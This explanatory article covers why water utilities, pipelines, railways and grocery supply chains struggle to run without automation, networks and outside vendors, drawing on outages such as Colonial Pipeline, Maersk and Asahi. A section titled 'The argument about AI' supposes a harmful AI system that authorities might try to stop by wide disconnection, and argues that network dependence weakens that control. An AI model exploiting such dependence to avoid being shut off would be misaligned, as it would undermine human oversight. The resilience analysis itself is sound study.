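# Why automated, internet-connected infrastructure and supply chains are hard to run offline

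## What running offline means

Running offline means delivering a service without the internet or other outside networks. Water, power, transport, health care, payments and food supply all worked that way within living memory. They now rely, to very different degrees, on automatic control, staff who log in remotely and software that other companies host. How long each service could continue without these has long mattered to engineers and emergency planners. It now also matters for artificial intelligence (AI), because AI systems work over the internet and cutting connections is one way people might try to stop a harmful system.

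A town's waterworks is a good first example because its parts form layers that the town can lose one at a time.

### The layers of a water works

The bottom layer consists of pumps, valves, and sensors that measure flow, pressure and tank level. The layer above is the industrial controller, usually called a programmable logic controller (PLC), a small computer that runs a pump or valve directly. NIST, the US standards agency, describes in its 2023 guide how these parts form a control loop. A sensor sends its measurement to the controller, which compares it with a target value, the set point, and sends a correction to a valve or motor. The loop repeats at intervals ranging from milliseconds to minutes. In a water works, the pump starts when the tank drops below its mark and stops when the tank has filled, so nobody has to be in the building.

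Supervisory control software, often called SCADA, sits above the controllers and lets operators watch and command many of them from one place. The controllers, this software and the networks between them make up the works' operational technology (OT), the computers and networks that monitor and control physical equipment. The office has its own information technology (IT) for email, payroll and billing. Outside dependencies are the things a service needs from other organisations to keep running, such as phone carriers, cloud software, equipment vendors and chemical deliveries.

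Control Global's *Rural water utility closes the distances* (2026) describes a rural utility in the US Midwest with nearly the full stack of connected automation. The utility supplies 16 small communities from seven wells and two treatment plants. Twenty remote units with controllers, located at wells, booster stations and tanks, connect to a central supervisory system over cellular, fibre and wireless links. Two outside software products handle instrument diagnostics and maintenance. The staff is small, and a faulty site can be 30 miles away.

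If the pumps at such a place stop, the tanks keep the taps running for a while. The Illinois General Assembly's *Section 604.1340 Elevated Storage* requires a system to store at least its average daily use, unless an engineering study supports another figure. The State of Connecticut's *Potable Water Storage Facilities* sets the same minimum for systems without fire protection, and allows less where the source and the treatment plant have standby power. A town therefore probably has about a day of water if its tanks are full, and less if they are half full or it has to fight a large fire. Pressure also falls as a tank drains, by 0.433 pounds per square inch for each foot of water lost. In *Back to Basics*, a University of Florida webinar on running plants by hand, Trygar (2022) advised teaching staff this calculation so that they can work out the water level from a plain pressure gauge if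 the level sensor fails.

When a controller fails, the equipment it switches on and off stops immediately. Operators can get around this with a switch on the equipment that has hand, off and automatic positions. Trygar advises making sure the "hand" position is wired directly to the relay that powers the motor. If an electrician has wired it through the controller instead, it fails along with the controller.

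Losing supervisory control should be less disruptive. The controllers store their own instructions, so the local process continues, but operators can no longer monitor it remotely or change anything without driving to the site. Trygar collected two real cases, with the towns' names disguised, that turned out very differently. In one, lightning wrecked a drinking-water plant's SCADA system while its newest and youngest operator was alone on shift. The operator followed the written procedures, maintained the water pressure and every chemical feed, and said afterwards that the instructions were easy to follow.

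The other plant treated wastewater. At about five in the afternoon, a circuit board in its supervisory computer failed, and the screens froze while showing normal operation. The controller stopped receiving commands and went dormant, which shut down all the operating equipment. Neither the evening operator nor the night operator walked the plant or noticed that the clock on the screen had stopped. At six the next morning, a trainee arrived and asked why the place smelled so bad and was so quiet. The plant needed more than three days to get back to producing water fit for reuse. Some of the difference between the two towns came from engineering, since a controller that shuts down when commands stop is a poor choice for a system run by a fragile computer. The rest came from the operators' habits and what each plant had on paper.

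Losing the office network may not interrupt a utility's water supply. American Water, the largest regulated water utility in the United States, took systems offline after a cyberattack in October 2024 and found no sign that its water and wastewater facilities were affected (American Water, 2024). It paused billing but continued to supply more than 14 million people, a figure from ABC News' *American Water cyberattack renews focus on protecting critical infrastructure*.

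Not every utility could count on that, because office and plant often share more than their staff realise. *CI Fortify* (2026), a guide from Australia's cyber security agency (the Australian Signals Directorate) and its foreign partners, lists commonly shared services, including log-in accounts, network addresses, security certificates, clock synchronisation, backups and physical servers. If the plant's operators log in through the office's account server, an attack on the office can lock them out of their control screens.

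Outside telecoms can fail within minutes. zdSCADA (2024), a company that hosts supervisory control for its customers, lost contact with many sites on AT&T's cellular network during an outage on 22 February 2024. About 70% of the AT&T sites were back by 5:39 a.m. Central time and about 95% by 10:27. Operators can't monitor their sites during an outage like that, but whether the pumps stop depends on what the controllers do without a connection. The Midwestern utility has backup routines that keep the system running on known pressure values if, for example, lightning cuts the fibre.

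A plant that has moved its supervisory control into the cloud is more exposed. Industrial Cyber's *UK's NCSC guides migrating SCADA systems to cloud for OT organizations* describes two arrangements that British officials distinguish. In one, the cloud sends commands to the plant. In the other, the plant sends only readings to the cloud and keeps control on site. If the cloud service fails, the first kind of plant loses supervisory control, while the second loses some analysis.

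Losing contact with vendors usually takes the longest to affect operations, because the operator may not need them until a part breaks or chemicals run low. Licences tied to a server connection may be an exception, since they could block an operator from acting in an emergency. TechInformed, a trade outlet, reports that US officials have asked suppliers to look for such licences.

The hand switch, the written procedures and the backup pressure routine are fallbacks. A fallback is another way to deliver a service when the normal way fails, usually at lower volume or quality.

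### Four kinds of disconnection

People use "offline" for at least four conditions, and much confusion comes from sliding between them.

| Condition | What is missing | What the works must have of its own |
|---|---|---|
| No internet | Cloud software, remote log-in, online support | Supervisory control on the premises and staff who can reach it |
| No outside companies | Carriers, vendors, contractors, deliveries of fuel and chemicals | Its own communication links, spare parts, stocks and skills |
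| No office network | Email and billing, plus any log-in or clock service the plant shares | Separate versions of those services inside the control network |
| No automation at all | Controllers and supervisory control | Switches that bypass the controllers, gauges, written procedures and enough people |

Passing one of these tests is little evidence of passing the others. John D'Aoust, who managed the treatment plant in Haverhill, Massachusetts, explained in WaterISAC's *Peer Use Case* (2020) that his staff of ten could run it with one person on site, and that it would keep running as long as it had chemicals and electricity. Both come from outside companies, so the plant would fail the test of running without them once its stocks and any standby power ran out. A plant that needs only one person on site also presumably relies heavily on its automation, so the test in the last row of the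 table is the worrying one.

The wastewater plant with the failed circuit board is an even clearer case, because nothing outside the plant had gone wrong and the equipment would have stopped with or without internet service. The drinking-water plant hit by lightning kept running with a lone operator and a binder, but the operator still needed chemicals that somebody had delivered. Running without the internet also differs in practice from running without outside companies. A private line rented from a phone company does not touch the public internet, so a waterworks that relies on one may keep running through an internet outage but lose half its wells when the carrier's service fails.

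Manual operation means that people do what automatic control normally does. NIST describes a plant stepping down from full automation, through an emergency mode in which operators do more, to manual operation with no automation. In December 2021, Massachusetts officials asked the state's public water systems whether they could run all treatment and distribution "manually" if SCADA went down. Hildick-Smith, Bulbul and Celona report in *Massachusetts Public Water System Cybersecurity Survey* that a high share of those that answered said yes, though small systems said so less often. They also wondered how many of these "manual" modes still relied on a local panel containing a networked controller. In those modes, a person would press the button, but the operation would still depend on automatic control.

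The survey has other limits. Only 105 of about 1,600 systems replied, and the researchers suspected that these were the keenest ones. Sixty-one of them reported how often they practised running by hand: 26 did so at least quarterly, 15 once a year, and 20 chose "other". Some of that practice may just have been coping with breakdowns.

Staffing is also a constraint. SCEMD, South Carolina's emergency management agency, expects that some water systems could return to manual operation after a cyberattack but that trained operators would be in short supply. Regulators can make a fallback a condition of the permit. For plants to run unattended, the *Wisconsin Administrative Code* requires manual override of every treatment function, battery backup for the control system and daily visits by an operator. Surface-water plants must first show six months of operation under SCADA.

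Reliability and resilience are also easy to confuse. Reliability is how seldom a service fails under ordinary conditions. Resilience is how much of it survives a severe disruption and how quickly the rest returns, so customers usually don't find out how resilient a service is until one happens. As a hypothetical example, a works that loses pressure for an hour every year is less reliable than one that runs for twenty years without a fault. But if a ruined server would shut the second works for three weeks and the first only until that evening, the second is less resilient.

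### Why "air-gapped" is usually the wrong word

An air gap is a complete break between a control system and every other network, with no cable or radio link across it. According to NIST, early operational technology (OT) stood alone, on specialised hardware with proprietary protocols. Operators then brought in standard computers and networks because they wanted remote access and a connection to their business systems, which left OT with "significantly less isolation" from the outside world. *Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology (OT)*, guidance that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre issued in January 2026 with agencies from six other countries, describes OT environments as "now more interconnected than ever". People still call equipment such as pumps air-gapped as a reassurance that nothing on the internet can reach it, but that description was more reasonable when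 OT stood alone.

Most present systems use logical separation, in which firewalls and software settings keep office traffic and plant traffic apart, often on equipment that both sides share. This can be good security, but the two sides are still connected, and a mistake or an intruder can change the rules that keep their traffic apart. The Australian Signals Directorate rates one common version, the virtual local area network, as only "minimally effective" and acceptable as a stopgap. Some connections are also undocumented. NCSC gives the example of an unsecured radio link inside a plant that does not appear on the network diagram. Even when systems are physically disconnected, staff carry files between them on removable drives, and the machine that checks those drives for malicious code may not have been updated.

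Some works do fit the description. In the Massachusetts survey, 28 of the 105 systems marked the question about remote access as not applicable, presumably because they had no SCADA system to access remotely.

Isolation is a more useful idea than the air gap. It means deliberately cutting a control system off from the internet, office networks and outside companies while keeping the service running, which is harder than disconnecting. The Australian Signals Directorate distinguishes isolation from physical separation, in which plant and office share no active equipment such as switches or servers. A plant might have its own switches and servers but still depend on a vendor's remote connection to stay running, so it would be physically separated but could not isolate for long. The Directorate's *CI Fortify* (2025) sets an ambitious target of three months in isolation.

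### The argument about AI

Concern about offline operation is older than concern about AI, and most of it has to do with storms, faults and hostile states. The link between the two subjects is an argument in four premises:

1. Automation and networking remove fallbacks.
2. Many essential services therefore cannot run offline for long.
3. Some AI emergencies might call for wide disconnection, meaning that authorities or companies cut large numbers of computers off from the internet.
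4. Dependence on the network therefore weakens the ability to stop an AI system that causes harm.

The first two premises are about pumps, hospitals, warehouses and the people who run them, so evidence from past outages applies to them directly. "For long" in the second needs to be a specific length of time, which will differ between a water tank and a payment network. The third is about AI, and its truth doesn't depend on whether water works can be run by hand. The fourth connects the two subjects. If disconnection would itself cut off water or food, the people with the power to order it might hesitate, or might have to reverse it before it had worked.

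The argument also depends on which kind of "offline" is meant. A wide disconnection would impose the no-internet condition on every service at once, and much of the no-outside-companies condition too, since suppliers would also be cut off. It would not in itself switch off any controllers. A plant might therefore keep running even if nobody can operate it by hand. But a plant with staff who are very good at manual operation might still fail if its chlorine supplier only takes orders online.

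## How automation removes the ability to run offline

Companies rarely decide to give up the ability to run offline. They install remote control, leave a retiring operator's post empty or sign a cheaper phone contract, and each step makes sense at the time. Years later, when they need to work the old way, the people, switches or wires are gone. Five changes account for most of the loss. Remote control replaces staff on site, equipment comes to need online services, companies scrap hand controls and paper procedures, operators lose practice, and the physical service comes to depend on office computer systems.

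### Remote control empties the sites

A pumping station with no automation needs somebody nearby to read the gauge and start the pump. Once the company automates the station and links it to a central control room, that person has little left to do. The company may keep the operator at first, but after a few years without trouble it stops filling the post. The station probably still has a hand switch, but the company no longer has enough people to run all of its stations manually.

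The staff shortage can be very large. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a water company has 200 unstaffed pumping stations and loses both remote control and automatic switching at all of them. Somebody has to visit each station every four hours to check the level and start or stop the pumps, and each visit takes half an hour including travel. That is 1,200 visits and 600 hours of work a day, or 25 people on duty around the clock. Filling one post day and night takes about five employees, because each works only 40 of the week's 168 hours and some of that time goes to holidays, sickness and training. The company therefore needs about 125 people to run the stations by hand, compared with about 15 for a control room with three people on duty.

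Those 15 people could not do the rounds even if they all left the control room. On twelve-hour shifts with no days off, seven or eight of them would be visiting stations at any time, and they would reach about 60 of the 200 stations every four hours.

The number of people needed depends heavily on the assumptions. If a visit takes an hour, which is plausible in a rural area, the company needs 250 people. If its tanks are big enough for one half-hour visit a day, it needs only about four people on duty and 21 employed, so more storage can greatly reduce the labour needed. Office staff, retired operators and neighbouring utilities could also cover some of the shortage if someone has trained them to operate the valves.

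### Equipment comes to need distant services

A pump controller that looks independent of the internet can still rely on services that need it. When an operator changes a set point, the control software first checks the operator's password with an account server. It then connects to the controller, and the two machines exchange certificates, which are digital identity documents with an expiry date. Checking that date requires a roughly correct clock, which usually gets its time from a server or a satellite signal. If a licence is tied to the vendor's server, it has to be checked there too.

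These dependencies fail at different speeds, so a short test can miss them. Losing the account server may block new log-ins at once, but a drifting clock or a certificate due for renewal may cause no trouble for weeks. A plant could work normally through an afternoon without internet and still lose access to its own controllers a month into a real isolation. The three months that Australian officials have set as a target would expose far more of these problems.

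A company whose own technicians once repaired its control system can gradually lose that ability after it hires a vendor to do the repairs remotely. Some years later, it may have no employees who can reload a controller's program, and it may not even have a copy of the program.

Railways are a good example of reliance on a few vendors. An interlocking is the logic that prevents a signaller from setting conflicting routes for two trains. Railways first built interlockings from mechanical parts, then electrical relays, and now increasingly software. *Railroads as Cyber-Physical Systems* (Athar, Kamal and colleagues, 2026) reports that rail systems often depend on a few suppliers, whose proprietary platforms stay in service for a long time and need the suppliers' remote access and updates. Some train functions also rely on satellite signals for position or timing. These dependencies create a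 risk of common-mode failure, in which several services fail at once because they share a component or weakness. For example, one bad update may stop two signalling functions that look independent on a diagram.

Something similar happened on a small scale in Denmark in 2022. Drivers at DSB, the state railway, relied on an app from an outside supplier, Supeo. When Supeo shut down its systems after an attack, DSB's trains stopped, although the attackers had not reached any train controls. Athar and colleagues chose their incidents as illustrations and give no market shares, so their review is better evidence that this dependence exists than of how widespread it is.

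The railway industry grades train automation from 0 to 4. At every grade below 4, people handle emergencies and degraded operation, which means running with some equipment out of action. At grade 4, trains run unattended and the system handles these too, so running the fallback is among the last jobs to be automated. Below that grade, rail equipment usually responds to trouble by stopping the trains, which protects passengers but does not keep the railway running offline.

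### Companies scrap the switches, the paper and the copper

When a plant replaces an old control panel, the new one usually has a touchscreen. The plant removes the old gauges and switches because keeping them would mean maintaining and testing two sets of equipment. Procedures and wiring drawings also move to a document server, where staff update only the electronic version, so the printed copies gradually go out of date. The young operator who kept a town's water running after a lightning strike had current written procedures to hand. If the plant had kept them only on its network, the lightning might have cut off access to them as well as disabling the controls.

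Telephone companies are doing the same thing on a much larger scale by retiring copper lines. Batteries at the telephone exchange, usually backed by a generator, send a small current down the same pair of copper wires that carries the voice, so a plain corded phone keeps working when the house has no power. Utilities have also used these lines for alarm diallers and slow data links from remote sites.

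Glass fibre carries no useful power, so the box on the customer's wall that converts the light signal needs mains electricity or a battery. A cellular replacement needs power at both the customer's device and the mast. A copper phone would have kept working in a power cut, but these replacements fail once their batteries run down, leaving customers without phone service when they most want to report the outage.

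Phone companies have decent reasons to retire copper. Running two networks costs more than running one, and parts for old exchanges are hard to find. Water got into copper joints, and a digger could cut the cable as easily as fibre. Households with only cordless phones already couldn't make calls during a power cut, which was copper's main advantage, because the base station plugs into the wall. But the loss of copper is also the hardest of these losses to undo, because nobody is likely to lay a national copper network again, whereas an electrician can refit a hand switch in a day or so.

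### Operators lose practice

Even if the switches are still there and enough people can reach them, those people also have to know what to do. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why they might not, using process plants as her main example. A designer who regards operators as unreliable automates as much of their work as possible. The operators keep whatever the designer could not work out how to automate, which tends to mean watching the machine and taking over when it goes wrong.

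Operators who take over from an automated system need a skill they no longer use. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level with a few well-timed actions, while a beginner overshoots, corrects and overshoots again. The timing fades without use, so an expert who has spent years watching a screen may perform like a beginner. As the process swings, the operator cannot easily tell whether the cause is a fault in the plant or a clumsy correction. Because people normally take over only when something has already gone wrong, they also need more skill than usual.

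Operators also lose their knowledge of the plant when it is automated, because they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result, and they remember best what they use often. Bainbridge reported a worry 43 years ago that automated plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have. Most of those former manual operators have presumably retired. A skilled operator also needs to know the plant's current state. Manual operators would come in 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to get a feel for the process, but an operator who has to take over when an alarm sounds has no time to do this.

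Operators also struggle to monitor automated systems. Experiments on vigilance found that even a highly motivated person cannot keep watching a display on which little happens for more than about half an hour. Making operators write down readings does not solve this, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. The two operators who sat through a night of frozen screens at the wastewater plant behaved much as this research would predict. Automatic control can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until the system can no longer do so.

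Bainbridge proposed giving operators a short period of hands-on control in every shift or, failing that, regular practice on a simulator, though a simulator can't reproduce faults that nobody has thought of. She also passed on a suggestion to wire the most important displays directly to the plant so that they would keep working if the computer failed. Her last irony is that the most reliable automation may need the greatest spending on training, because its operators get the least practice.

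Some of the best recent measurements come from medicine. During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. It compared 795 procedures done without AI in the three months before the software arrived with 648 done without AI in the three months after. The share of procedures in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). In 20 randomised trials, using AI had raised detection by about eight points.

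The study had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, so anything else that changed that winter could have contributed to the drop. The later patients were slightly younger, which would lower detection, but more of them were men, which would raise it. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) treats the result as a signal that still needs testing.

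A later Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such loss. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after it was taken away. The researchers measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. Among the six experienced doctors, that share was 28.3% before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. Among the seven less experienced doctors, it rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3% afterwards, which was not significantly different from the starting rate after adjusting for differences between patients. Some individual doctors' rates rose and others fell.

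The two results may be compatible. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped, so the harm might wear off once the AI is gone. That would be good news for a hospital giving up AI permanently. It would be less reassuring in an outage, which is closer to the Polish situation because people lose a tool they were using until the day before.

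Other medical studies measure how much skill people lose when they stop practising altogether. *Microsurgical skill decay in novices one year after training*, from November 2026, found that beginners kept about 76% of their gain in speed and 68% of their reduction in errors after a year. *Low Frequency, High Complexity* (2025) found that proficiency in a heart ultrasound examination that emergency doctors use during cardiac arrest fell by more than 30% in six months without practice or retraining. *Surgery and technical skill decay*, a 2025 review, includes an experiment in which 38 people with no surgical experience learned two tasks. Those who kept practising maintained their performance, while those who stopped had declined at three months and further at six.

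How quickly people lose a skill varies a lot by task. According to *Evidence for recency of practice standards for regulated health practitioners in Australia* (2023), skill in emergency airway management and defibrillation drops within four to six months of training, while skill in inserting dialysis catheters lasts more than a year. The studies it reviews differ on how much skill people lose.

None of this evidence comes from a control room, and some of it applies better than the rest. Spotting a polyp is a test of visual attention, so it is closer to watching screens than to running pumps by hand. The colonoscopy doctors also kept doing the physical procedure themselves, whereas an operator at an automated plant may not have touched a valve for years. The studies of lapsed practice are closer to that operator's situation, but many tested novices, and an operator with ten years of manual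 experience would probably retain more. A waterworks operator with a full tank also has time to look up a forgotten step, unlike someone treating a cardiac arrest.

If control-room skills fade about as fast as medical skills, the 15 Massachusetts water systems that reported practising manual operation once a year are probably not practising often enough. Operators who joined after the automation never learned to run the system manually, so they depend on written procedures. The lightning case suggests that such procedures can be good enough for a beginner to follow under pressure.

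### The office becomes part of the plant

Colonial Pipeline carries petrol, diesel and jet fuel through 5,500 miles of pipe and supplies nearly half the fuel used on the US East Coast. Its chief executive told a House committee that it had about 950 employees (Blount, 2021, *Testimony of Joseph Blount*). On 7 May 2021 the company discovered that a criminal group called DarkSide had encrypted its office systems and was demanding a ransom. The pipeline stopped that morning and did not restart until the afternoon of 12 May. Drivers fought in queues for petrol, and some filled bags with fuel.

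The attackers who hit Colonial Pipeline in 2021 are not known to have touched the equipment that moves the fuel, although people often describe the incident as an attack on a pipeline. Joseph Blount, the company's chief executive, testified about what they reached at a June 2021 hearing, published as the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *Threats to Critical Infrastructure* (2022). They probably got in through an old remote-access account protected only by a password, and they copied data and encrypted office machines. A month after the attack, investigators from the security firm Mandiant had found no evidence that they had entered the operational technology.

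Colonial Pipeline stopped the flow of fuel itself, on the order of a control-room supervisor. In prepared testimony quoted in Oil & Gas Journal's *Senators query Colonial Pipeline CEO about cyberattack shutdown*, CEO Blount said the aim was to keep the malware from spreading to the control network "if it had not already". The company did not know whether it had, and probably could not have known for days. It also could not rule out a physical attack. Staff drove 29,000 miles along the route and read pressure gauges by eye. Some news reports at the time said Colonial shut down because it could no longer bill for fuel, but Blount's testimony doesn't support that explanation.

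The restart is better evidence that the pipeline had come to depend on office IT systems. Blount told the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs that the company spent the first week restoring the critical IT systems it needed to bring the pipeline back safely. Evidently the pipeline did not need every IT system, since fuel was flowing a month later while seven finance systems were still being restored. But it did need some of them, and losing those was enough to hold up the fuel even if the pipeline's controls were untouched.

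American Water paused its billing in 2024 and kept supplying water. Doing the same may be harder for a fuel pipeline, partly because of what it carries. Every customer of a water utility gets the same water, and the meters keep recording use while billing is paused. A fuel pipeline carries separate batches for different owners, so the operator has to know who owns each batch and where to deliver it. If that information exists only in a scheduling system, losing the system can leave the operator with no safe or lawful way to run the pipeline, even if the pumps still work.

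According to Oil & Gas Journal, Blount said that many of the older Colonial workers who knew how to run the system manually had been retiring. The company returned some segments to manual operation, but its executives judged that paying the ransom and restarting with computerised controls would be faster. They paid about $4.4 million the day after the attack, but the decryption tool they received worked imperfectly.

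### Why companies let fallbacks go

Automation has benefits, and a company that drops an old fallback may get a better service in exchange. But the company's calculation leaves out the losses that a failure would cause everyone else. In another hypothetical example, a fallback costs a utility $2 million a year. Without it, a severe failure that the fallback would have prevented happens once in 50 years on average, and costs the utility $20 million and everyone else $180 million. The utility's own expected loss is $0.4 million a year, so it saves a net $1.6 million a year by dropping the fallback. The total expected loss, including everyone else's, is $4 million a year, twice what the fallback costs.

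Economists call a loss that falls on outsiders an externality, and Colonial's managers seem not to have counted theirs. Senator Maggie Hassan asked Blount whether any of the company's cost-benefit analyses had included the effect of a cyberattack on consumers or the US economy. He replied, "I would not say that we approached it that way." He also said that the board had never refused money for safety or security. Both answers can be true, because a company can spend freely on protecting its own asset without assigning anyone to estimate the losses of people queuing for petrol.

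Companies' staffing cuts also weaken each other's fallback plans. A utility with 15 operators may count on borrowing some from its neighbours, but they may have none to spare if they have also cut down to 15 and the same fault hits them all. Keeping the extra 110 people from the staffing example would mean charging customers every year for staff who have little to do in most years. Few managers would want to defend that charge to a regulator, so fallbacks often survive only where a permit requires them, as Wisconsin's does for unattended treatment plants.

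### Geer's case for keeping the old ways

In *A Rubicon*, a 2018 essay for the Hoover Institution, the computer-security specialist Dan Geer argues that governments should treat preserving non-digital methods as a matter of national security. He starts from the claim that risk comes from dependence, including indirect dependence. For example, a shop that doesn't use satellites itself still depends on them if its payment company does.

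Protection against an intelligent opponent requires a backup that fails in different ways from the original. In The Cipher Brief's interview *An Exclusive Chat with Cyber Legend Dan Geer*, Geer gives the example of a digger cutting a cable. A second cable solves that problem because diggers cut cables at random, but it does much less against an opponent, who can use the same trick on both. Two identical servers likewise have identical flaws. Geer holds that manual methods almost never share a way of failing with one another, while software systems almost always do.

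He then argues that it is cheaper to keep existing manual systems now, because they are already paid for and rebuilding them after they have decayed would be unaffordable. Waiting also makes the problem worse, since longer gaps between failures encourage people to feel safe and depend on the network even more. His main example is cash, which Massachusetts was the only state to require shops to accept at the time. He concedes that manual methods are often inefficient, but considers this a small sacrifice for resilience.

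An obvious objection is that an idle fallback is neither cheap nor reliable. A copper wire in the ground is "already paid for", but the crew that repairs it is not, and in the staffing example most of the cost is wages, which recur every year. Unused skills decay, as Bainbridge said and the medical studies mostly confirm. A neglected fallback may even do harm if managers take bigger risks because they trust it. Geer partly anticipates this objection by asking for an analogue option that people use continuously, which addresses the decay but raises the cost.

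He also overrates old technology in his claim about failure modes. In August 2023 somebody halted trains in Poland by sending a stop command over an old railway radio system that could not check who sent it. Athar and colleagues note that the attack required no malware and no access through the office network. Manual methods also have shared weaknesses. Crews visiting 200 pumping stations all need passable roads, fuel and a way to communicate, and an epidemic could keep many of them at home in the same week.

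Geer is most persuasive about fallbacks that people use in ordinary weeks, because regular use covers part of the cost of upkeep and quickly shows when something has broken. Examples include paying with cash and having operators run the plant by hand for an hour during a shift. The manual hour costs far less than keeping 110 people in reserve, but it would not get anybody to 200 pumping stations every four hours. A company that wants to survive that failure probably has to buy bigger tanks or make sure that each station's controller can work on its own.

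## How supply chains depend on software and small stocks

A pump may stop as soon as its controller fails, but a supermarket that loses its ordering software will look normal for a day or two because it is still selling goods that arrived before the failure. How long this lasts depends on how much stock the supermarket and its suppliers hold, and they have been using software to reduce that stock for decades.

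### The journey of a bag of peas

Suppose a Belgian factory freezes peas and a British supermarket chain sells them. An order typically starts at the till, which records each bag sold. A forecasting program combines those records with the season, the weather and any planned promotions to estimate how many bags each shop will sell over the next few days. An ordering program subtracts what the shop should already have and orders the rest from the chain's distribution centre. The distribution centre's software does the same calculation for all the shops together and sends an order to the factory, usually as an automatic message between the two companies' computers.

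The factory keeps its peas in a cold store with thousands of identical pallet positions, and warehouse software records which pallet is where. Another program books a refrigerated lorry and an unloading slot at the distribution centre. Because the peas cross a customs border, somebody has to file an electronic declaration, and the haulier needs a reference number from the customs system before the lorry can board a ferry. Controllers in the trailer and the shop's freezer keep the peas at about minus 18°C and log the temperature. At the till, software looks up the price and a payment company approves the customer's card, though some terminals can take card payments offline.

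When this software fails, a factory can have a full cold store, a fuelled lorry and a willing driver and still deliver nothing. If the warehouse software fails, nobody knows where the peas are among thousands of pallets. Workers can search the aisles with a torch, but a store that uses cranes to fetch pallets may have no aisles for people to use. If the customs system fails, the lorry waits at the port. If the temperature log is missing, the supermarket may reject peas that are still cold, because nobody can show that they stayed cold on the way. If ordering fails, the lorry stays parked because the driver doesn't know where to go or how much to take.

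People can do most of this by telephone for one product, but it is hard to do for thousands. In an invented example, a distribution centre serves 100 shops that each order 5,000 different products a day, which makes 500,000 order lines. A clerk who writes down ten lines a minute gets through 4,800 in an eight-hour day, so the centre would need more than 100 clerks. If each shop orders only its 500 most important products, 11 clerks are enough. Ordering by hand therefore works best when a company gives up most of its range, which customers who only need food can tolerate for quite a while.

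### Why the stocks are small

Just-in-time supply means businesses receive goods shortly before they need them, so they don't have to store many. Toyota developed it for car factories in the decades after the Second World War, and retailers adopted much the same idea.

More frequent deliveries let a shop hold less stock. A shop that sells 70 bags of peas a week and gets one delivery a week needs room for 70 bags and holds 35 on average. With daily deliveries, it needs room for 10 and holds 5 on average. It also keeps a few spare bags in case the forecast is wrong, and a better forecast lets it keep fewer. With less stock, the retailer spends less on rent and throws away less food, and its customers get fresher food.

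Shops can keep small stocks partly because software lets them order thousands of products every day, which would be impractical by hand. Losing the ordering system is therefore worse for a modern shop than it would have been for an old-fashioned grocer, because the shop only keeps enough stock for daily deliveries and its staff could perhaps organise one delivery a week.

### Time to survive and time to recover

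Two measures help show whether a stock will outlast an outage. Time to recover is how long a disrupted supplier, factory or process takes to return to full function. Time to survive is the longest the whole system can go without that supplier, factory or process before its performance suffers. If time to survive is longer than time to recover, the disruption need not affect customers. *Identifying Risks and Mitigating Disruptions in the Automotive Supply Chain* (Simchi-Levi, Schmidt and colleagues, 2015) presents both measures, which the researchers developed for practical use during a three-year project between MIT and the Ford Motor Company.

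In an example with invented numbers, a grocery chain holds three days of stock when an attack disables its ordering system for ten days. Staff using phones and paper can handle 40% of the usual volume. If sales continue at the normal rate, the stock shrinks by 0.6 of a day's supply each day and runs out after 3 ÷ 0.6 = 5 days. For the other five days, the chain can't meet 60% of demand, so it loses three days' worth of sales in all.

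Without manual ordering, the shelves would be empty after three days and the chain would lose seven of the ten days' sales. With manual ordering but no stock, it would lose six days' sales. To avoid a shortage over the ten days, staff would have to handle 70% of the volume by hand.

The example leaves out some complications. If customers panic and buy 50% more than usual, the stock lasts less than three days even with the phones working. The three-day average may also combine one day of milk with several weeks of tinned beans, so a sensible chain would use its phone calls to order milk first. The shortage also continues after the outage ends. If the warehouses can send out only 10% more than normal once ordering returns, refilling three days of stock takes a month.

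The risk from a disruption can vary widely between suppliers. Ford had up to ten tiers of suppliers between itself and its raw materials, and in 2011 a flood at a second-tier supplier forced it to stop making one of its most profitable product lines worldwide. Simchi-Levi and colleagues later examined 4,534 sites. A disruption at 2,773 of them would not have reduced Ford's production, while at 408 the loss would have been very high. For many suppliers, the time to survive was less than a week. The paper disguises Ford's data, so the exact counts may not mean much, but the dangerous sites were often ones that nobody had been monitoring, including makers of cheap parts.

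Suppliers also tend to be optimistic about how fast they could recover. Time to survive is useful because Ford could calculate it from stocks and alternative sources without relying on suppliers' claims.

### What staff managed by hand

The grocery example depends heavily on the share of volume that people can handle manually, and the 40% figure was a guess. Two large companies have since learned their own shares.

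In June 2017, malware called NotPetya wiped computers across Maersk, the Danish shipping company, which then had nearly a fifth of the world's container shipping capacity. The ships were unharmed, but terminals could no longer read the electronic files that listed what was in each container, so lorries queued outside the gates. Staff took bookings through WhatsApp and private email accounts. Maersk's chairman, Jim Hagemann Snabe, said at Davos in January 2018 that the company had rebuilt 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs in ten days and that volumes had fallen by only 20%.

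If the grocery chain could handle 80% by hand, its three days of stock would last 15 days and the outage would cause no shortage. But Snabe's figure probably overstates how much can be done by hand, because much of the cargo that Maersk moved in those ten days must have been booked or at sea before the attack, and cargo at sea acts like a stock. Maersk's recovery also needed luck. According to Andy Greenberg's 2018 account in *Wired*, the only surviving copy of a crucial log-in database was in Ghana, on a machine that a power cut had taken offline before the malware could reach it.

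A ransomware attack on 29 September 2025 stopped the ordering and shipping systems in Japan of Asahi, a Japanese drinks and food company. Its six breweries there were making beer again within days, but the company still could not take orders normally. Staff took orders by phone and fax and wrote them down. Electronic ordering began to return only in December, and the company expected deliveries to be normal by February 2026.

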